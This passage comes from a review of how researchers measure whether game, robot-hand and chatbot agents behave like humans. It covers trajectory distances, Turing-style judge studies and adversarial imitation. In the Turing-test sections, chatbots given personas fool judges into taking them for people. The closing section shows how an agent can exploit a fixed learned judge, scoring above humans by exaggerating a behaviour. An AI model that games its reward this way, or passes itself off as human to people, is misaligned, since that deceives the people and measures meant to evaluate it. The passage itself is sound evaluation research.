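Other critics looked for behaviour that no person could produce and, according to Science (2025), found that Centaur could recall too many digits and respond with superhuman reaction times. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such behaviour to the model's lack of basic human limits, and adds that predicting behaviour successfully doesn't explain it. That objection matters most if the goal is a model whose processes resemble those of people. Namazova and colleagues accept that someone who only wants artificial participants for trying out an experiment can do without an explanation, but that person still needs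 realistic rollouts. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), however, describes the data from models like Centaur as often hard to distinguish from human behaviour, though it also calls for continually checking any such simulator against new human data.

### Aligning two runs

To compare rollouts with recordings, one needs a distance between whole trajectories. Subtracting them step by step is too strict, because a visitor who sets off one second late would differ from an otherwise identical visitor at every moment of the walk. *Dynamic time warping* allows either trajectory to pause while the other catches up. Let d(xᵢ, yⱼ) be the distance between element i of one sequence and element j of the other. The lowest cost of matching the first i elements of x with the first j elements of y is then:

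D(i, j) = d(xᵢ, yⱼ) + min{ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) }

The three terms in the minimum correspond to advancing along x only, along y only, or along both. A program computes a value for each pair in order, and the last value is the warping distance.

Suppose one visitor waits at reception for a second and then walks, with positions (0, 0, 1, 2), while another stops for a second halfway, with positions (0, 1, 1, 2). Warping matches both of the first visitor's zeros to the second visitor's only zero, and the first visitor's only 1 to both of the second visitor's 1s. Every match is exact, so the distance is 0. An agent that stood at reception for an hour before walking to the door would also get 0. Ignoring timing in this way is fine if the question is which route people take, but it is a serious omission if hesitation or rhythm is part of what human-like means.

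When there are several human recordings and several agent runs, researchers usually average the distance over all pairs of one human and one agent trajectory. This rewards an agent for staying near the middle of the human range. Suppose that visitors walk 0, 1 or 2 metres from the left-hand wall, in equal numbers. A new visitor is on average 0.89 metres from a recorded one. An agent that always walks 1 metre from the wall averages 0.67 metres, so it scores better than a real visitor, as did the agent that always took the left-hand corridor.

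### Comparing collections

The *Wasserstein distance* ignores which run a moment came from and compares the two collections as if they were heaps of sand. It is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other:

W(P, Q) = min Σ γᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here γᵢⱼ is the share of sand that moves from xᵢ to yⱼ, and the minimum is over all ways of moving the sand that use up heap P and produce heap Q. The distance does not depend on the order of events. If one person walks from reception to the door, (0, 1, 2), and another walks from the door to reception, (2, 1, 0), their pooled positions are the same, so the distance is 0.

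| Two runs | Sum of step-by-step differences | Warping distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, 2) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two cases, one distance detects a difference that the other misses, which is a good reason to report both. Neither distance detects the difference in the last pair, where one visitor waits, steps forward and comes back, while the other steps forward, comes back and then waits.

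One way to recover some of the order is to pool short stretches of movement instead of single positions. Colbert and Saeedi (2022), in *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, did this for characters in a video-game maze. They cut each run into overlapping stretches of 4 to 32 time steps and shifted every stretch to start from the same point, so that only the movement counted and not the place. They compared the two collections using the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), given here in its squared form:

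MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

The function k measures how similar two stretches are, from 1 for identical ones down to 0. The first two terms are the average similarity of stretches within each collection, and the last is the similarity between stretches from different collections. If the collections come from the same distribution, the terms cancel.

Some discrepancy always arises by chance, so Colbert and Saeedi used a two-sample test. They repeatedly drew small samples from the humans and from the agent, measured the discrepancy between them, and took a low percentile of the results, such as the tenth, as a threshold. Then they mixed the two collections and drew pairs of samples from the mixture. Their p-value is the share of these pairs whose discrepancy exceeded the threshold. With the tenth percentile, it is about 90% if the agent moves exactly as people do, and falls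 towards zero as they diverge.

Using the p-value as a measure of similarity is unusual, because it also depends on the sample size. With large enough samples, even a trivial difference would push it to zero. Scores are therefore comparable only within one set-up.

In the maze, which held tokens to collect and enemies to avoid, a character following a hand-written route planner scored 0%. On stretches of four steps, a reinforcement learning agent scored 74%, while two human players scored 70% when compared with each other. On stretches of 16 steps, the humans scored 79% and the agent 75%. The agent's lead on four-step stretches is probably partly due to the test's design, which compared the agent with the two humans pooled, and the pool lies between the two players.

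The agent was also less human-like than these figures suggest. It took 288 steps to get through each segment of the maze, while the two people took 190 and 222. The test used stretches of at most 32 steps, cut from runs that could last 10,000, so it could compare how characters turn and accelerate but could not detect that one of them took a roundabout route. Colbert and Saeedi also applied the test to the two agents from the *Navigation Turing Test* study, and it ranked them as the human judges had, but with only two agents, a random ranking would have matched the judges half the time.

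### Building an agent from human movements

The most detailed evidence on these distances comes from the robot-hand experiments of Guo and colleagues. The simulated hand had to open a door, hammer in a nail, turn a pen to a given angle, and carry a ball to a target. Each task had 25 human demonstrations, 22 for training and three for testing.

Their method, *Macro Action Quantization* (MAQ), forces the agent to build its behaviour out of human pieces. A window slides along the demonstrations and cuts out every run of, typically, nine consecutive actions, called a macro action. A neural network, the encoder, compresses each macro action m and the situation in which it began into a list of numbers, e. The program replaces e with the nearest entry eₖ in a small codebook, usually of 16 entries. A second network, the decoder, uses that entry and the situation to reconstruct the nine actions as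 m̃. Training minimises:

‖m − m̃‖² + ‖e − eₖ‖² (adjusting the codebook) + 0.25 × ‖e − eₖ‖² (adjusting the encoder)

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the others pull the codebook entries and the encoder's outputs closer together. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the agent chooses one of the 16 entries instead of controlling the joints directly. The decoder turns that choice into nine actions suited to the situation, and then the agent chooses again. The agent can therefore pursue reward only through movements that resemble those in the demonstrations.

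Guo and colleagues added MAQ to three standard learning algorithms. SAC learns from its own attempts alone, IQL learns first from the demonstrations and then from its own attempts, and RLPD mixes the two throughout. They calculated warping and Wasserstein distances to the three test recordings, separately for actions (the commands to the hand) and states (which also include the position of the object). To make tasks comparable, they rescaled each distance:

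score = 1 − (agent's distance − human distance) / (random agent's distance − human distance)

An agent scores 1 if it is as close to the recordings as people are to one another, and 0 if it moves at random. SAC scored −1.10 for states on the hammer task because it had learned to do something even less like hammering than random movement.

Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, extended the method. Their version, HiMAQ, has two codebooks. It maps each piece of behaviour to one of up to 64 fine-grained entries, and then maps that entry to one of 16 coarser ones, which goes to the decoder. The hammer results from the two papers show what the warping scores miss:

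| Agent on the hammer task | Warping score, actions | Warping score, states | Nail driven in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.47 | −0.16 | 0% |
| RLPD | 0.37 | −0.03 | 100% |
| MAQ+IQL | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0% |
| HiMAQ+IQL | 0.94 | 0.68 | 87% |
| MAQ+RLPD | 0.94 | 0.68 | 56% |
| HiMAQ+RLPD | 0.94 | 0.67 | 62% |
| People (training recordings) | 0.83 | 0.51 | 100% |

MAQ+IQL never drove the nail in and HiMAQ+IQL usually did, yet their scores differ by only 0.02 for actions and 0.04 for states. HiMAQ+IQL's Wasserstein score for states was slightly lower, at 0.73 compared with 0.75. Plain RLPD succeeded every time with a state score near zero. All the human demonstrations ended with the nail driven in, so an agent that never manages it differs from them in the most obvious way. But the nail has little effect on the distances, which mostly compare the positions of a many-jointed hand,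 and MAQ's hands move like human ones because of how MAQ builds their movements.

The time limit partly explains the failures. The benchmark stops every attempt after 200 steps, but the people who recorded the demonstrations took 451 steps on average to drive in the nail, so an agent that hammered at a human pace would run out of time. When Guo and colleagues allowed 450 steps, MAQ+RLPD's success rate rose from 56% to 72%. All four distances from the human recordings also grew, by between 12% and 25%, although they describe the agent's human-likeness as maintained. Part of the growth in the warping distances may come from summing over more steps.

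Changes to the method had similarly uneven effects. When Guo and colleagues varied the length of MAQ+RLPD's macro actions, success across the four tasks was 25% with single actions and 52% with runs of nine, but the Wasserstein score for actions was 0.70 at both lengths. Luqman and colleagues report that changing the size of the finer codebook changed human-likeness by less than 0.05 but changed success substantially. HiMAQ+RLPD is an exception, since its average state warping score rose from 0.53 to 0.62, but most of their other figures fit this description.

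### What a score of 1 means

The last row of the hammer table, which neither paper reports, applies the rescaling formula to Guo and colleagues' published raw distances between the training and test recordings. Both sets of recordings show people, so one would expect scores of about 1, but the scores are 0.83 and 0.51. MAQ+IQL, which drove in no nails, scores higher on both.

The likely explanation is the way the human reference distance is calculated. If the program averages over all nine pairs of the three test recordings, three of those pairs compare a recording with itself, at distance zero, which would shrink the reference by about a third. Consistent with this, the reference averages 68% of the distance between training and test recordings over the four tasks and four measures. If this explanation is right, a new human demonstration would not score 1, and an agent scoring between the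 human level and 1 is closer to the test recordings than another person would be.

| Task | People (training recordings) | MAQ+IQL | MAQ+RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Hammer | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Pen | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Relocate (the ball) | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

*Warping scores for actions.*

On three of the four tasks, the agents already score above the human level, so a further rise in the score is no longer evidence of progress. Only the ball task leaves clear room for improvement. The agents could be scoring above humans because they settle into the middle of the human range, like the walker who always keeps 1 metre from the wall. It could also be partly luck, since each task has only three test recordings.

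The same doubt applies to HiMAQ's improvement over MAQ. The state warping score, averaged over the tasks, rose from 0.64 to 0.67 with IQL, from 0.56 to 0.63 with SAC and from 0.56 to 0.62 with RLPD. Each agent was trained only three times, and the scores typically varied by 0.10 or more between training runs. The increase in IQL's success rate, from 39% to 68%, is much better evidence that HiMAQ improved on MAQ in some respect.

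The recordings are also an imperfect sample of human movement. People made them by controlling the simulated hand remotely, which made some of the movement jerky. One of Luqman and colleagues' evaluators mistook a human demonstration for a machine's because the hand overshot the target and corrected itself twice. An agent that reproduced this fault would match the recordings more closely but would move less like a person using their own hand.

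### Checking the distances against people

Both teams also ran paired tests against human demonstrations, Guo and colleagues with 19 evaluators and Luqman and colleagues with 22.

| Agent | Win rate against humans, Guo and colleagues | Win rate against humans, Luqman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| HiMAQ+RLPD | – | 43% |
| HiMAQ+IQL | – | 38% |
| HiMAQ+SAC | – | 34% |
| MAQ+RLPD | 39% | 37% |
| MAQ+SAC | 34% | 33% |
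| MAQ+IQL | 32% | 32% |
| RLPD | 24% | 25% |
| Behavioural cloning | 24% | 24% |
| SAC | 19% | 18% |
| IQL | 13% | 13% |

The two studies agree closely about the seven agents they share. They also broadly support the distance measures, because agents built from human movements score better on them and fool more people. The measures match the finer ordering less well. Plain IQL was closer to the recordings than plain RLPD on the average of all four measures, but it fooled about half as many evaluators, though the two tied when Guo and colleagues had evaluators compare agents with one another. HiMAQ+RLPD's lead over MAQ+RLPD is too small to be strong evidence of a difference, because with the trials spread evenly, each agent in the second study had about 53 trials, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

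Evaluators didn't always penalise failure either. On the hammer task, five of Guo and colleagues' evaluators ranked the human demonstration first, and four ranked MAQ+IQL first, although that agent never completed the task in testing. They liked how MAQ agents took aim and struck repeatedly, whereas plain RLPD drove the nail in with one violent blow. If the goal is to pass as human in a short clip, a measure that ignores task success may be nearly right. Anyone who wants simulated hands to match what people accomplish with a hammer would need to measure success separately.

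The second study is a weaker check on the distances than it appears. For each agent and task, Luqman and colleagues recorded 25 runs, ranked them by a mixture of task success and human-likeness score, and drew the clips from the top five. They treated every agent the same way, but the procedure still favours agents whose best runs are much better than their typical ones. Evaluators never saw the runs with poor combined scores, so the study can't establish whether people would also have found those runs less human-like, which one needs to know before trusting the score. The 43% for HiMAQ+RLPD also describes its better runs rather than its typical ones.

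In the rankings that also compared agents with one another, MAQ+RLPD's win rate fell from 71% in the first study to 48% in the second because its opponents changed, not because it had become less human-like. Luqman and colleagues left behavioural cloning and the three plain reinforcement learners out of the second study, so MAQ+RLPD was compared only with humans and other agents built from human movements. Its win rate in direct comparisons with humans hardly changed.

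## What can human judges tell apart, and what sways them?

The main argument for using human judges is that they can object to anything they see in a run, whereas a distance between trajectories covers only what its designer chose to record. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of videos of a game character crossing a map and asked which one moved more like a human and why. One judge complained that a character ignored the health items along its way, which few people would think to include in a formula for navigation. Another reasoned that a human would generally take the easiest route, and so picked the machine, which had taken a more direct route than the human.

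### An agent that judges could not pick out

Milani and colleagues wanted an agent that would pass the paired test of Devlin and colleagues, whose two agents had both failed it. They watched those agents swing the camera wildly, run into walls and sometimes move too slowly. They then retrained one of them with a penalty for each fault and finer steering (14 possible actions instead of eight), and called the result the reward-shaping agent. It took about 12 seconds to reach its goal, much like the other two, so a difference in skill could not explain a difference in the judges' verdicts.

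The judges were paid crowdworkers. Each watched six pairs of videos, with a human in one video and one of the agents in the other, and chose the one that navigated more like a human would in the real world. Fifty judges saw each of the two old agents, and 92 saw the new reward-shaping agent. The median judge picked the human in five of six pairs (an accuracy of 0.83) against either old agent, but in only three of six (0.50) against the new one. Zuniga, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation*, had already studied written comments on an agent that passed this kind of test.

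Milani and colleagues count an agent as passing if the 95% confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy includes 0.50. An agent can therefore pass because the study collected too little data to distinguish the judges' accuracy from chance, which is more likely in smaller studies. With only four judgements, three of them correct, the interval would easily include 0.50 and the agent would pass.

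To show that an agent is about as convincing as a human, a researcher has to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. For example, ruling out that judges' accuracy is below 45% or above 55% takes about 400 independent judgements, even if exactly half of them are correct.

The interval for the new agent's median runs from 0.50 to 0.50, but this is weak evidence that the agent meets this standard. Each judge's score is a whole number of pairs out of six, so the median can hardly move. A panel of 92 judges who were each right 55% of the time would usually also have a median of three out of six. When the researchers repeatedly drew 50 of the 92 judges at random, the interval ran from 0.44 to 0.63 on average.

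The 92 judges also all saw the same six pairs. Their 552 answers are good evidence about those six clips of the agent but much weaker evidence about its behaviour in general, and adding more judges would not change that. The clips were at least typical, because Milani and colleagues drew them at random from 100 recordings, whereas Luqman and colleagues showed their evaluators each robot hand's better runs.

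### The reasons judges gave

Two researchers sorted 395 of the judges' written explanations by the kind of behaviour mentioned. Smoothness of movement was the most common label, making up about 40% of the labels for the more human-like character and 49% for the less human-like one. Judges also often mentioned whether a character seemed to know where it was going and whether it responded to its surroundings.

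The judges gave much the same reasons whichever agent they had seen. Looking for the jerkier character works well against a jerky agent, but stops working once a developer has trained the jerkiness out. The reward-shaping agent probably passed for this reason, since judges complain about two of the three faults it was penalised for, camera swings and collisions. The verdicts do not show whether its routes also resembled human routes.

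Judges who were right more than 80% of the time tended to describe the human-like character as smooth. The others more often cited smoothness as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly. Which assumption works better depends on the agent, and the second group would do better with an agent that moves very smoothly.

The judges' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They reported the same median certainty for the reward-shaping agent, where they were guessing, as for one of the old agents, where they were typically right five times in six. Experience with video games made no detectable difference. Milani and colleagues suspect this is because everybody knows what walking and running look like, and they expect experience to matter more in a full game.

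Some judges also answered a different question from the one on the screen, which asked about real-world movement. In a sample of 53 explanations, only two clearly concerned real-world movement, while 11 concerned video-game play and most of the rest were unclear. One judge, thinking about a human body, objected that a real person would hurt themselves jumping from such a height. Another, thinking about a human with a controller, took a brief bump into a wall as a sign that a distracted player had looked away. A studio needs the first kind of judgement to make believable characters and the second to make artificial playtesters, so an average over both doesn't suit either purpose very well.

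### More human than the humans

In the BotPrize, a contest built on the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004*, judges could test how a character reacted to them, which judges watching a video cannot do. They played in the same arena as the bots and the other humans, and used a special gun to tag opponents as human or bot. UT^2, from the University of Texas at Austin, and MirrorBot, by the programmer Mihai Polceanu, both won in 2012. Judges took each of them for human about 52% of the time, compared with an average of about 40% for the human players.

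MirrorBot picked a nearby player who did not seem hostile, recorded that player's movements and repeated them after a short delay. The copied movements were human, but the social effect was probably more important. A judge who jumped or turned saw the other character do the same, which ordinary game bots did not do. Human players who were busy fighting may well have responded to the judge less than MirrorBot did. The method needs another player to copy, so it would not help an agent walking alone in a corridor.

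Milani and colleagues cite earlier work in which judging became part of the game. Some players concentrated on winning and others on identifying bots, which made the verdicts unreliable.

Studies of conversation have since produced the same kind of result. In May 2026, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published a three-party Turing test in the journal PNAS. A judge held two text chats at once, one with a person and one with a program, for five or 15 minutes, and then had to say which was the person. The researchers told some programs only that they were taking part in a Turing test, and gave others a persona as well. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes the persona as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang well. The figures for programs without the persona come from UC San Diego's *AI can seem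 more human than real humans*.

| System | Instructions | Judges chose it as the human | Distance from 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 56% | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No persona | 38% | 12 |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 36% | 14 |
| ELIZA (a simple 1960s chatbot) | Baseline | 23% | 27 |
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 21% | 29 |

Many reports treated GPT-4.5's 73% as the best score, which it is if the aim is to fool people. But a match with humans is measured by distance from 50% in either direction, so Llama's 56% is better evidence of one. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reports that Llama's score was statistically indistinguishable from the human level. By the same measure, GPT-4.5 was harder to tell from a person without the persona, at 36%, than with it.

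The judges presumably expected a machine to sound helpful, formal and well informed. The persona is close to the opposite, and further from that expectation than the average participant is. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) mentions a judge who was 87% confident that a partner with "human vibes" was human, but the partner was GPT-4.5. The program always plays this one character, so it does not match any human population, but each judge met it too few times to notice.

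Whether 50% is the score to match depends on the test's format. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test by Jones and Bergen in which the judge had only one partner and said whether it was a person. Judges called GPT-4 human in 49.7% of games and real people human in 66%, so GPT-4 was well short of the human level. The BotPrize also had judges rate players separately, so the level to match there was the human players' 40%.

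### People and classifiers notice different things

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues extended such tests from language to vision in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 26 October 2026). They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, and ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. The language tasks were captioning a picture, giving the first word that comes to mind, and holding a conversation. The vision tasks were naming the main colour of an image, naming three objects in it, and moving one's eyes across it. Their manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the details.

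In most of these tests, the judge saw one answer, or one conversation, and said whether it came from a human or a machine. The researchers summarised the verdicts as an *imitation detectability*:

D = ½ × [P(judge says human | human answer) + P(judge says machine | machine answer)]

D is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0.5 for one who guesses. It is also 0.5 for a judge who calls everything human, which is why the formula needs both terms. For captions, judges recognised 67% of the human answers and 46% of the machine ones, so D is about 0.57. D was 0.53 for word associations and 0.57 for conversations.

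These values are close to chance, but not equal to it. Judges called human captions human 67% of the time and machine captions human 54% of the time, a 13-point gap across more than 22,000 responses. In a paired test, where judges can compare a human and a machine sample directly, the same sensitivity would probably give an accuracy of around 60%. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) got a similar figure in *The Collective Turing Test*, where judges shown a real Reddit discussion beside one written by language models picked the real one 61% of the time. They note that the models fooled people more often than the 30% traditionally required to pass a Turing test. That threshold is a poor one, because 61% is far above chance with 1,205 judgements, and because, as Wellyanto and colleagues point out, Turing offered his figure as a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not as the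 criterion.

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, programs that learn a boundary between two sets of examples, to do the judges' job. Four of the tasks allow a direct comparison:

| Task | Human answers recognised by people | Machine answers recognised by people | Human answers recognised by classifier | Machine answers recognised by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | 72% | 83% |
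| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 65% | 67% |
| Naming objects | 53% | 63% | 90% | 72% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 79% | 80% |

The caption classifier did better than people, even though it hadn't seen the pictures. The conversation classifier worked from single sentences, while people read the whole exchange. Classifiers also did better on word associations, though people did better on colours. Many of the machine answers that people accepted as human were therefore measurably different from human ones, but in ways people don't check, such as how often each kind of answer appears over thousands of responses.

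People and the classifier disagreed most clearly about BlenderBot, an older chatbot from Meta. When two copies of it talked to each other, people judged the conversation human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they did for conversations between two real people (64%). But the classifier detected BlenderBot more easily than any other language model in the study. The researchers suggest that people attend to the meaning of a conversation, while classifiers use the statistics of its sentences. If so, developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot depending on whether they relied on human judges or a classifier.

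Part of the classifiers' advantage comes from practice, since they had thousands of labelled examples and people had no training. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on only as many examples as people saw in a practice round with feedback, people did better than the classifiers on captions and about equally well on conversations. The classifiers still did better on word associations, objects and eye movements. The feedback helped people only slightly, and the effect was not statistically significant. Thirty-three AI experts recognised machine answers in the language tasks more often than other judges, but were no better at recognising human ones.

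A general-purpose chatbot not trained as a judge may be less skilled than the classifiers. When Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues used ChatGPT as an untrained judge, it beat people on the three vision tasks but trailed them by nearly ten points on captions. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a test in which seven chatbots acted as judges and identified just three AI participants in 98 tries.

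The eye-movement task also showed why any result near 50% is weak evidence on its own that an agent is human-like. When the researchers laid recorded eye movements over the wrong pictures as a check, judges did no better than chance. They spotted a crude fake, in which the eyes stayed on one random point throughout, 82% of the time, but they mostly could not tell whether a sequence of glances related to the picture. When such judges fail to distinguish an agent from a person, the likeliest explanation is that they can't read eye movements. A study needs to show that its judges can catch an agent with a known fault of about the size that matters before their failure to catch another agent means much.

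### Watching and questioning

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues were surprised that the machines did so well in conversations that judges only read, so they built an app in which judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The judges identified the machine every time. They asked about family and age, and the program sometimes refused to answer and said it was an AI. Differences in typing speed and reply length also helped the judges.

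Antipov (2026), a Russian report on the study, notes that this perfect record covered only ten conversations. Judges who are right 80% of the time would get ten out of ten about once in nine attempts, so the true accuracy could be well below 100%. GPT-3.5 was also several generations old by the time the study appeared. In a larger follow-up, 28 judges had 188 trials with Llama 3 70B, whose safeguards the researchers had switched off. The judges no longer identified the model every time, though they did better the longer the conversation went on. Refusals therefore probably explain much of the judges' success in the first version. Refusals are a real difference from human behaviour, but they result from a company's safety policy and are weak evidence of how well the model converses.

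Longer exposure seems to help mainly when judges can use it to ask questions. In the conversations that people only read, more exchanges made only a slight difference. Bouleimen and colleagues found no clear effect of length in Reddit threads, though they had expected longer threads to be easier to judge. Accuracy peaked at eight comments and was close to chance at 16, perhaps because readers got tired.

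An agent's score also depends on the people it is compared with. Judges called BlenderBot human 67% of the time when it talked to a copy of itself, but only 49% of the time when it talked to a person, because the person's side of the conversation showed them what BlenderBot lacked. A dull or distracted human makes an agent look better, and recruiting livelier participants can lower its win rate.

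Judges' accounts of what they noticed are also only partly reliable. Bouleimen and colleagues asked their judges which cues they had used, and analysed the answers of the 58 best judges. Most mentioned style, especially tone. They said the machine threads lacked sarcasm and humour and were too formal or polite. Some also said the machine comments were too long, although the researchers had told the models to write about as many words as the people had. The researchers suspect that the models put less information into the same number of words. If so, the judges noticed a real fault but described it wrongly, and a developer who responded by shortening the comments would be fixing the wrong problem.

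### Human-like in which respect?

A forced choice produces one bit of information per pair, and discards whatever the judge thought the agent got right. Questionnaires can recover some of it. Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026), in *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, used responses from 373 participants to develop separate measures of how human-like people find text chatbots, of the kind that companies use for customer service. They applied factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, and arranged the results under three headings:

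- Appearance, with one measure of the overall impression and one of specific human-like features.
- Capacity, with four measures: the capacity to feel and desire, to communicate, to choose and to think.
- Personality, with three measures: competence, warmth and morality.

A chatbot that seems warm but not very bright could easily get the same win rate as one that seems clever but cold. The persona in Jones and Bergen's test may have made GPT-4.5 seem less competent and still won it more votes. A company that wants its chatbot to seem competent would need different parts of the questionnaire from a game studio that wants a character to seem to have desires. Ischen, Wang and Smit also recommend keeping direct questions about human-likeness alongside the indirect ones, because a person can see a chatbot as warm and still regard it as a machine.

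The ratings measure perception. A chatbot rated highly on the capacity to feel has convinced people that it feels, which is enough if the goal is a believable character. The rating is no evidence that the chatbot arrives at its actions the way people do.

### Seeming like someone in particular

The judges in the studies so far relied on a general idea of a human, whereas Wellyanto and colleagues gave theirs a stricter standard, a person they knew. In their Personal Imitation Game, a judge chats for up to ten minutes with two partners under false names. One partner, the *target*, is a friend of the judge and behaves normally, and the other is an impersonator. The three discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbid questions such as what the judge gave the friend for their birthday.

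In ten groups of three friends, judges tried to recognise a friend from ten minutes of text while another friend tried to imitate that person. They found the real target in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), but their average confidence was 80%. People are evidently not very good at this task and overestimate how well they do it.

The researchers then built an impersonator of the paper's lead author by giving the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro a personality profile, a description of his writing style, a short autobiography and relevant extracts from an archive of 434,085 messages. Twenty of his friends took part without knowing that a machine was involved. Judges chose the program over a human friend imitating the author in seven of ten rounds, and over the real author in seven of 20.

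The drop from 70% to 35% is consistent with the program imitating the author better than his friends could, but not as well as he could play himself, though the numbers are too small to establish that. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, and the rounds also differed in topic and order. The interval for how often judges identify the real author runs from 43% to 82%, so the program could be a near-perfect copy or an easily detected one. Wellyanto and colleagues do not claim that the program passed, although it would have passed by the criterion Milani and colleagues used for game characters.

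The friends' comments are more informative than the score. Several recognised the style but found it overdone, with too many emojis or "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. One noticed that the program opened a conversation with a favourite phrase that the author usually saved for the end. Another insulted the program and became suspicious when it didn't return the insult. The program had the right words in its instructions but used them too often, much as an agent that researchers train for smoothness can end up too smooth. No list of features would have included the timing of a favourite phrase, and a judge who had never met the author could not have noticed that the timing was wrong.

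Only six of the 20 friends said afterwards that they had suspected an AI, and the researchers' direct question may have prompted some of that suspicion. Most of those who turned the program down had therefore taken it for a human who wasn't their friend. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a related study, the Individual Turing Test, in which machine imitations of a volunteer failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. A score from strangers is weak evidence of how an artificial colleague would fare with people who worked with the real one.

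## What happens when a trained judge supplies the reward?

Human judges are too slow to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The two game agents that Devlin and colleagues tested in 2021 had each trained for 20 million steps, and no panel could have watched more than a small fraction of them. A program that judged as people do could score every attempt, so the researchers built six candidate programs and called the approach the automated Navigation Turing Test.

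Each candidate was a classifier that learned to tell human players from agents. The classifiers trained on 100 recordings of four human players and 198 recordings of agents, each labelled as human or agent. Human verdicts cost too much to use for training, so the researchers kept them for the test. The test used 20 pairs of videos that human judges had already compared. Twelve pairs showed a human and an agent, and eight showed two different agents. None of the players or agent versions in these videos had appeared in the training data.

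| What the classifier received | Picked the human over the agent | Agreed with the judges about two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Positions on the map, one at a time | 85.0% | 47.5% |
| Positions on the map, in sequence | 85.0% | 40.0% |
| Video frames, one at a time | 63.3% | 22.5% |
| Video frames, in sequence | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| A picture of the whole route from above | 58.3% | 52.5% |
| The video squeezed into one image, a line per frame | 71.7% | 47.5% |

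The two classifiers that received only positions did best at identifying the human, although the human judges had never seen coordinates. One of them processes each position separately, so it can't detect jerky movement, yet judges in the later study by Milani and colleagues mentioned smoothness most often. It probably distinguished the agents from the human by where they walked. If so, its verdicts matched people's for different reasons, and an agent trained to score well on it would walk in the right places but still move jerkily.

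When both videos showed agents, none of the six classifiers did much better than chance. With only eight pairs, the result is rough, but this comparison matters most for a reward. Reinforcement learning compares an agent's attempts with one another, so a judge that can only tell agents from humans gives it little to learn from. Agents can also learn to exploit a classifier that never changes, which is why Devlin and colleagues recommended against using theirs as a reward.

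### Retraining the judge

The obvious remedy is to keep training the judge as the agent changes. Ho and Ermon had worked out a method of this kind in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). The judge in such a method is called a *discriminator*, and training goes round a loop:

1. The agent acts, and the program stores each situation it met together with the action it took.
2. The discriminator trains on a mixture of these pairs and pairs from human recordings. For any pair, it outputs D, the probability that the pair came from a human.
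3. The agent trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises with D (log D is a common choice).
4. The agent acts again, the discriminator trains on the new behaviour, and the loop repeats.

If training succeeds, the agent encounters each situation, and takes each action in it, as often as people do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the discriminator then can't distinguish the agent's behaviour from people's, so its output D is 0.5 everywhere.

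Adversarial imitation avoids a weakness of behavioural cloning, which trains the agent only on situations that people got into. Half of the discriminator's data comes from the agent's own rollouts. A walker that drifts off course and ends up facing the wall gets a low reward because no visitor stands there.

The reward exists only to make the agent's behaviour match the recordings. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) notes that this reward might not correspond to any true reward, meaning anything the recorded people were trying to achieve. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) adds that human runs are not guaranteed to score best under it.

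### Why a fixed judge rewards overshooting

A small calculation shows how an agent can outscore the humans it is supposed to copy. Let x measure how much a walker slows down before a corner. Suppose that the old agents' values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that visitors' values have the same spread around a mean of 1. The best possible discriminator, whose formula appears in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022), divides the human density by the sum of the two densities:

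D(x) = p_human(x) / (p_human(x) + p_agent(x))

For these two distributions, the ratio of agent density to human density is e^−(x − 0.5), which gives:

D(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − 0.5)) = sigmoid(x − 0.5)

A typical visitor, at x = 1, scores 0.62. A walker at x = 3 scores 0.92, although only about one visitor in 44 slows down that much. The higher score is correct for the mixture the discriminator was trained on, where about 12 in 13 values near 3 came from visitors, because the old agents almost never slowed down that much. The team is using a discriminator trained to tell visitors from old agents as a measure of how visitors walk. If the discriminator stays fixed, the reward keeps rising with x, and the agent does best by coming almost to a halt at every corner.

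Suppose the agent has followed this reward and its values now centre on 3. The next table gives D for the original discriminator and for two ways of retraining it.

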